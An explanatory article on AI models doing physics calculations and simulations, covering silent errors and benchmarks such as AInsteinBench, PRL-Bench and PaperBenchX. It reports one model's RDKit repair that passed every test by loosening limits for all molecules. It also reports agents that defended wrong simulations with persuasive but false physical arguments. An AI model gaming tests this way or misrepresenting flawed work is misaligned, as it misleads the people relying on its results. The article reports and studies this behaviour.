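Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. People still have to check the formal statement, but they don't have to read the proof.

A simulation can run to the end and produce plausible numbers even if it solves the wrong equations, or solves the right ones too coarsely. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives an example from molecular dynamics, where a program calculates how atoms move over many tiny time steps. Suppose a user asks for a temperature of 300 kelvin and steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 kelvin, the results are obviously unphysical, but if it uses steps of 3 femtoseconds, the simulation finishes normally and gets the thermodynamics wrong, which only someone who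 reads the script would notice.

A quick check also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and Lean can identify a successful one. Without a check, the model has to choose an attempt at random, so its chance of being right stays at 20%. The same kind of check provides automatic rewards in training.

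### A wormhole with negative masses

Duston, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AInsteinBench*, traced one silent mistake in detail. Their test has 244 tasks from six widely used scientific software packages. In one task, a model had to write the code that sets up a wormhole connecting two massive objects, as the starting point for a simulation in general relativity. The shape of space depends on a quantity ψ, and squared distances are ψ⁴ times as large as in flat space:

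ψ = Σ 1 / ( |sinh(μn)| √(x² + y² + (z + coth(μn))²) ), summed over all whole numbers n.

Each term acts like a mass on the z-axis, and μ controls the wormhole's throat. The n = 0 term is 1, although it looks undefined because sinh(0) is zero and coth(0) is infinite. Close to n = 0, the square root is almost equal to |coth(μn)|, and |sinh(μn)| times |coth(μn)| is cosh(μn), which approaches 1.

The model's code left out the absolute value and counted the n = 0 term as zero. Since sinh is negative for negative n, half of the masses became negative.

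The effect is easy to calculate at the point halfway between the objects, where x, y and z are all zero and each term simplifies to 1/cosh(μn). With μ = 1.2, the correct sum is 1 + 2(0.552 + 0.180 + 0.055 + …), or 2.62, so ψ⁴ is about 47. In the model's version, the terms for n and −n cancel, so ψ is zero there and everywhere else on the plane midway between the objects.

The code had the right overall structure and ran. Duston and colleagues caught the mistake by comparing the code's output with reference data. The largest value of one component was 2.26 instead of 80.18, and changing two lines corrected it.

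An obvious check, substituting ψ into Laplace's equation, would have missed the mistake. Einstein's equations require this wormhole's ψ to satisfy that equation, a standard one for gravity in empty space, but each term satisfies it separately, so a sum with the wrong signs does too. A better check is whether ψ approaches 1 far from the objects, where space should be flat. The model's ψ approaches 0. A relativist who thought of this check could run it in seconds.

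The same formula shows how an unconverged calculation can give a wrong value that doesn't look wrong by itself. A program has to stop adding terms somewhere. If it stops at n = ±1, ψ⁴ at the midpoint is about 20. If it stops at n = ±3, the value is 44, and with many more terms it settles at 47.

Passing a set of tests is also weaker evidence of correctness than passing Lean's proof checker. RDKit, a chemistry package, should reject any molecule whose atoms cannot fit together in three dimensions. One model's repair to RDKit passed all the tests but made it accept impossible molecules, because the repair relaxed the limits for every molecule when only certain strained rings needed it.

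Models sometimes find a good check themselves. In OpenMM, a molecular dynamics package, the calculated energy of some electrically charged systems depended on α, a setting of the numerical method that should not affect the physics. A model ran one charged particle with two values of α and found that the energies differed by about 1.3 kilojoules per mole. It then derived the missing term, and adding it reduced the difference to about 0.001. Finer numerical settings reduced it further to 0.00002, as expected if the rest was numerical error.

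The best model on AInsteinBench, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 44.0% of the tasks. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Duston and colleagues left out long-running simulations, so the results are better evidence of silent mistakes than of difficulty with long computations.

### How often a simulation solves the wrong problem

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are. The team gave models 220 written requests for MOOSE simulations on subjects such as heat and fluid flow. MOOSE is a widely used engineering package whose input files list the terms of the equations one by one, so the team could write a program that compares the equations in a model's file with those in an expert's without running the simulation.

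Of the files that ran, 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 59% of GPT-5.4's and 60% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's described a different problem from the one requested. The most common faults were wrong coefficients and wrong boundary conditions. In a smaller set that the team solved in full, 56 of 63 faulty files gave results that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, compared with 6 of 48 files that passed every check.

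Newer models did not consistently do better. The failure rate was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra. These rates probably overstate how often the models would fail in normal use, because each model had only one attempt per request and the team ran the OpenAI models with reasoning turned off.

The checking program then gave models a list of their mistakes to repair. When the program checked against the expert's equations, this helped more than asking the models to check their own work. In practice, no expert's version would be available, so the team also had each model write down how it understood the request and used that as the standard. For three of the seven models, the list then did more harm than good. In most cases where it made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, the model had misread the request and changed its code to match the misreading.

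Song and colleagues conclude that the hard part is stating the intended problem correctly. A mathematics test normally gives the model a correctly stated problem, and a repaired physics question comes close to doing so. Asking a model to explain its result may not reveal a mistake. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong simulations with consistent, sophisticated physical arguments, and further prompting only produced more such arguments.

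### Physics papers turned into tasks

*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, into research tasks. It uses papers based on derivations and numerical work, and excludes those that needed experiments, large datasets, heavy computing or specialised simulation software. Each task gives a motivation and a precise goal but not the method. Its several parts depend on each other as little as possible, so that one mistake does not spoil the later parts.

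In April 2026, the team reported results for six models. Each model tried every task five times and could run code but not search the web. GPT-5 marked the final answers and key steps out of 100.

| Model | Overall | Best field | Weakest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 | Quantum information, 47.6 | Astrophysics, 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40.1 | Quantum information, 43.7 | Statistical physics, 25.9 |
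| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 37.8 | Quantum information, 42.7 | Statistical physics, 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4 | High-energy physics, 40.5 | Astrophysics, 28.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | Quantum information, 40.4 | High-energy physics, 31.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.9 | Quantum information, 38.2 | Statistical physics, 25.7 |

For most models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong physical model or formula. Calculation errors made up roughly 20–30%, and faulty derivations about 8–13%. But 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after repeated derivations and self-corrections. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor planning over a long task.

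Models may lose some marks because of flaws in the test. In one sample task, they have to calculate how the energy of a quantum system on a 5 × 5 grid changes with the strength of an interaction. The method is approximate, yet the answer key gives 29.2609913710 and no tolerance. Two careful calculations would probably disagree well before the tenth decimal place. Another part of the same task is worth five points according to its heading and eight according to the key.

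Specialists cross-checked the tasks in PRL-Bench, but similar precautions did not prevent defects in other physics tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on CritPt rose from 17.7% to 54.6% when Ansari and colleagues corrected the questions and marking. PRL-Bench could have fewer defects than CritPt, but its scores are still weak evidence of a gap in late 2026, because some tasks could be defective and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested are now old.

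### Reproducing a paper from scratch

A more recent test, *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence. Specialists chose a central claim from each of 93 published papers and confirmed that they could reproduce it with the available software. An agent receives the paper, a description of what to deliver and the same software. Within a time limit of 4 to 72 hours, it must rebuild the experiment as a computer simulation and submit everything needed to run it again.

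The evaluators then delete the agent's results, rerun its programs and mark only what the rerun produces. A typical task has 38 criteria, and GPT-5.6-Sol judges those that need scientific interpretation. The score is a weighted average of the criteria, and a paper counts as fully reproduced above 90%. These are the results for six of the ten agents:

| Model | Fully reproduced | Average score | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
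|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.98% | 59.1% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.9% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9.7% | 55.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5% | 52.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7.5% | 45.5% | 59.9% | 57.5% | 41.1% |
| HY3 | 2.2% | 27.5% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 papers, one more than Claude Fable 5.1. There were 71 papers that no agent fully reproduced. Yet GPT-6 Astra had solved 49 of the 50 research problems in TheoPhysEval.

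The 90% threshold makes the contrast look sharper than it is. If a task has 38 equally weighted criteria and an agent independently meets each with a probability of 90%, the agent would pass only 46% of the time, because it can miss at most three. But GPT-6 Astra's average of 59% is also low, so the threshold explains only part of the shortfall.

Wu and colleagues describe the weakest stage as validation, which covers the analysis of results and the evidence for the paper's claim. An agent can score low on validation without being bad at checking its work, because a wrong shape or material at the start also leads to results that fail to support the claim. On a task about coupling light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation.

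The agents could see the results reported in the paper, so the lack of an easy check cannot explain all of these failures. Several agents finished simulating a smartphone antenna, but their results did not match the published performance. The remaining difficulty was finding and fixing the cause.

Scores also depended heavily on the field. The ten agents averaged 84% in computational materials science and 34% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces. Eight of the twelve research areas involve antennas, optical devices or similar technology. The overall score would have been higher with more materials science in the set, so the 14% does not represent science in general.

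### Open problems in physics and mathematics

Ansari and colleagues also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents were similar to those that had settled open mathematical conjectures, but they made much less progress than in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. The team reports this informally in their conclusion and does not list the problems, give the number of attempts or provide a matched set of problems from mathematics.

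*OpenProblemBench* reports a result in the opposite direction. Each agent had up to 12 hours per problem in both subjects, with no web access. GPT-6 Astra solved 8 of 36 physics problems (22%) and 1 of 46 mathematics problems (2%), according to Qwen3.8-Max, one of the four judge models. If those nine successes had fallen at random among the 82 problems, at least eight would have been in physics only about one time in 200.

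The paper attributes the difference largely to the choice of problems. The team wanted problems with solutions that were relatively easy to check. In mathematics, this favoured broad, long-standing conjectures, such as Goldbach's from 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Many of the physics problems instead ask for an extension of a specific construction, and one comes from work first posted in 2025. Several are also mostly mathematics. Neither this result nor the Yale-led team's experience therefore shows that models are better at one subject than the other.

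The marking is uncertain too. No human experts confirmed the solutions, and the four judges' counts of problems solved by GPT-6 Astra ranged from 9 to 15. All four counted the same eight problems as solved, seven of them in physics.

One of the failures shows that two calculations can agree and both be wrong. Kimi K3 wrote a program to count certain patterns on networks and compared it with a second program that tried every possibility. Their results matched because both programs used the same incorrect convention. A separate mathematical identity exposed the mistake.

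Models did contribute to new physics in 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this interaction not to occur. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists who worked on the paper verified it.

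In October, the physicist Nathaniel Craig proposed a way to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known elementary particles, on a grid of points. Physicists had lacked a definition that fully handles its interactions. 凤凰网's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026) reports that Craig already had the idea but could not prove that it covered every necessary case. GPT-6 Astra led that part of the proof.

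Both results are derivations that other physicists can check. *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, similarly reports that AI has advanced quickly where Lean or an independent recalculation can verify a result, but not in quantum gravity, where even the goals are unclear and no existing machine could test a theory. Better checking of simulations would not solve the problem in quantum gravity, which is a lack of experiments.

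### What the long tasks measure

PRL-Bench is the closest of these tests to scientific calculation, since most of its marks are for formulas and numbers. AInsteinBench also requires an agent to find and change the right files in a large program. PaperBenchX requires an agent to use specialist software, work within time limits and keep careful records. An agent that saves the right number without the program that produced it gets no credit for that number. These are real research skills, but a model can lack them and still calculate well.

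Scientific calculation also takes judgement. A paper rarely lists every setting, so an agent has to decide how fine a grid to use and when a result has converged. Set problems hardly test this.

Length alone does not seem to be the obstacle. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026), a physicist reports that Claude Opus 5.5 recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. This is a single success with a known answer, but it suggests that models can sustain at least some long calculations.

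Checking may also be getting easier. Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the wrong reference solutions in TheoPhysEval, told Kagan-Kans that he now has GPT-6 Astra check one of his old papers for errors each day, and that it comments on nearly all of them. These checks are still much weaker than Lean's, because a person has to decide whether each comment is right.

Models also score low on several mathematics tests of comparable length. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. But that test and OpenProblemBench are difficult because they use problems that nobody had solved, whereas specialists had already reproduced every result in PaperBenchX.

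The nearest mathematical counterpart to PaperBenchX is probably Autoform-Hard, the set of computer-checked tasks on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 87.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 14% on PaperBenchX. One would expect such a difference if quick, reliable feedback on each step makes long work much easier, but it does not measure the gap between the subjects, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model and the tasks are not matched.
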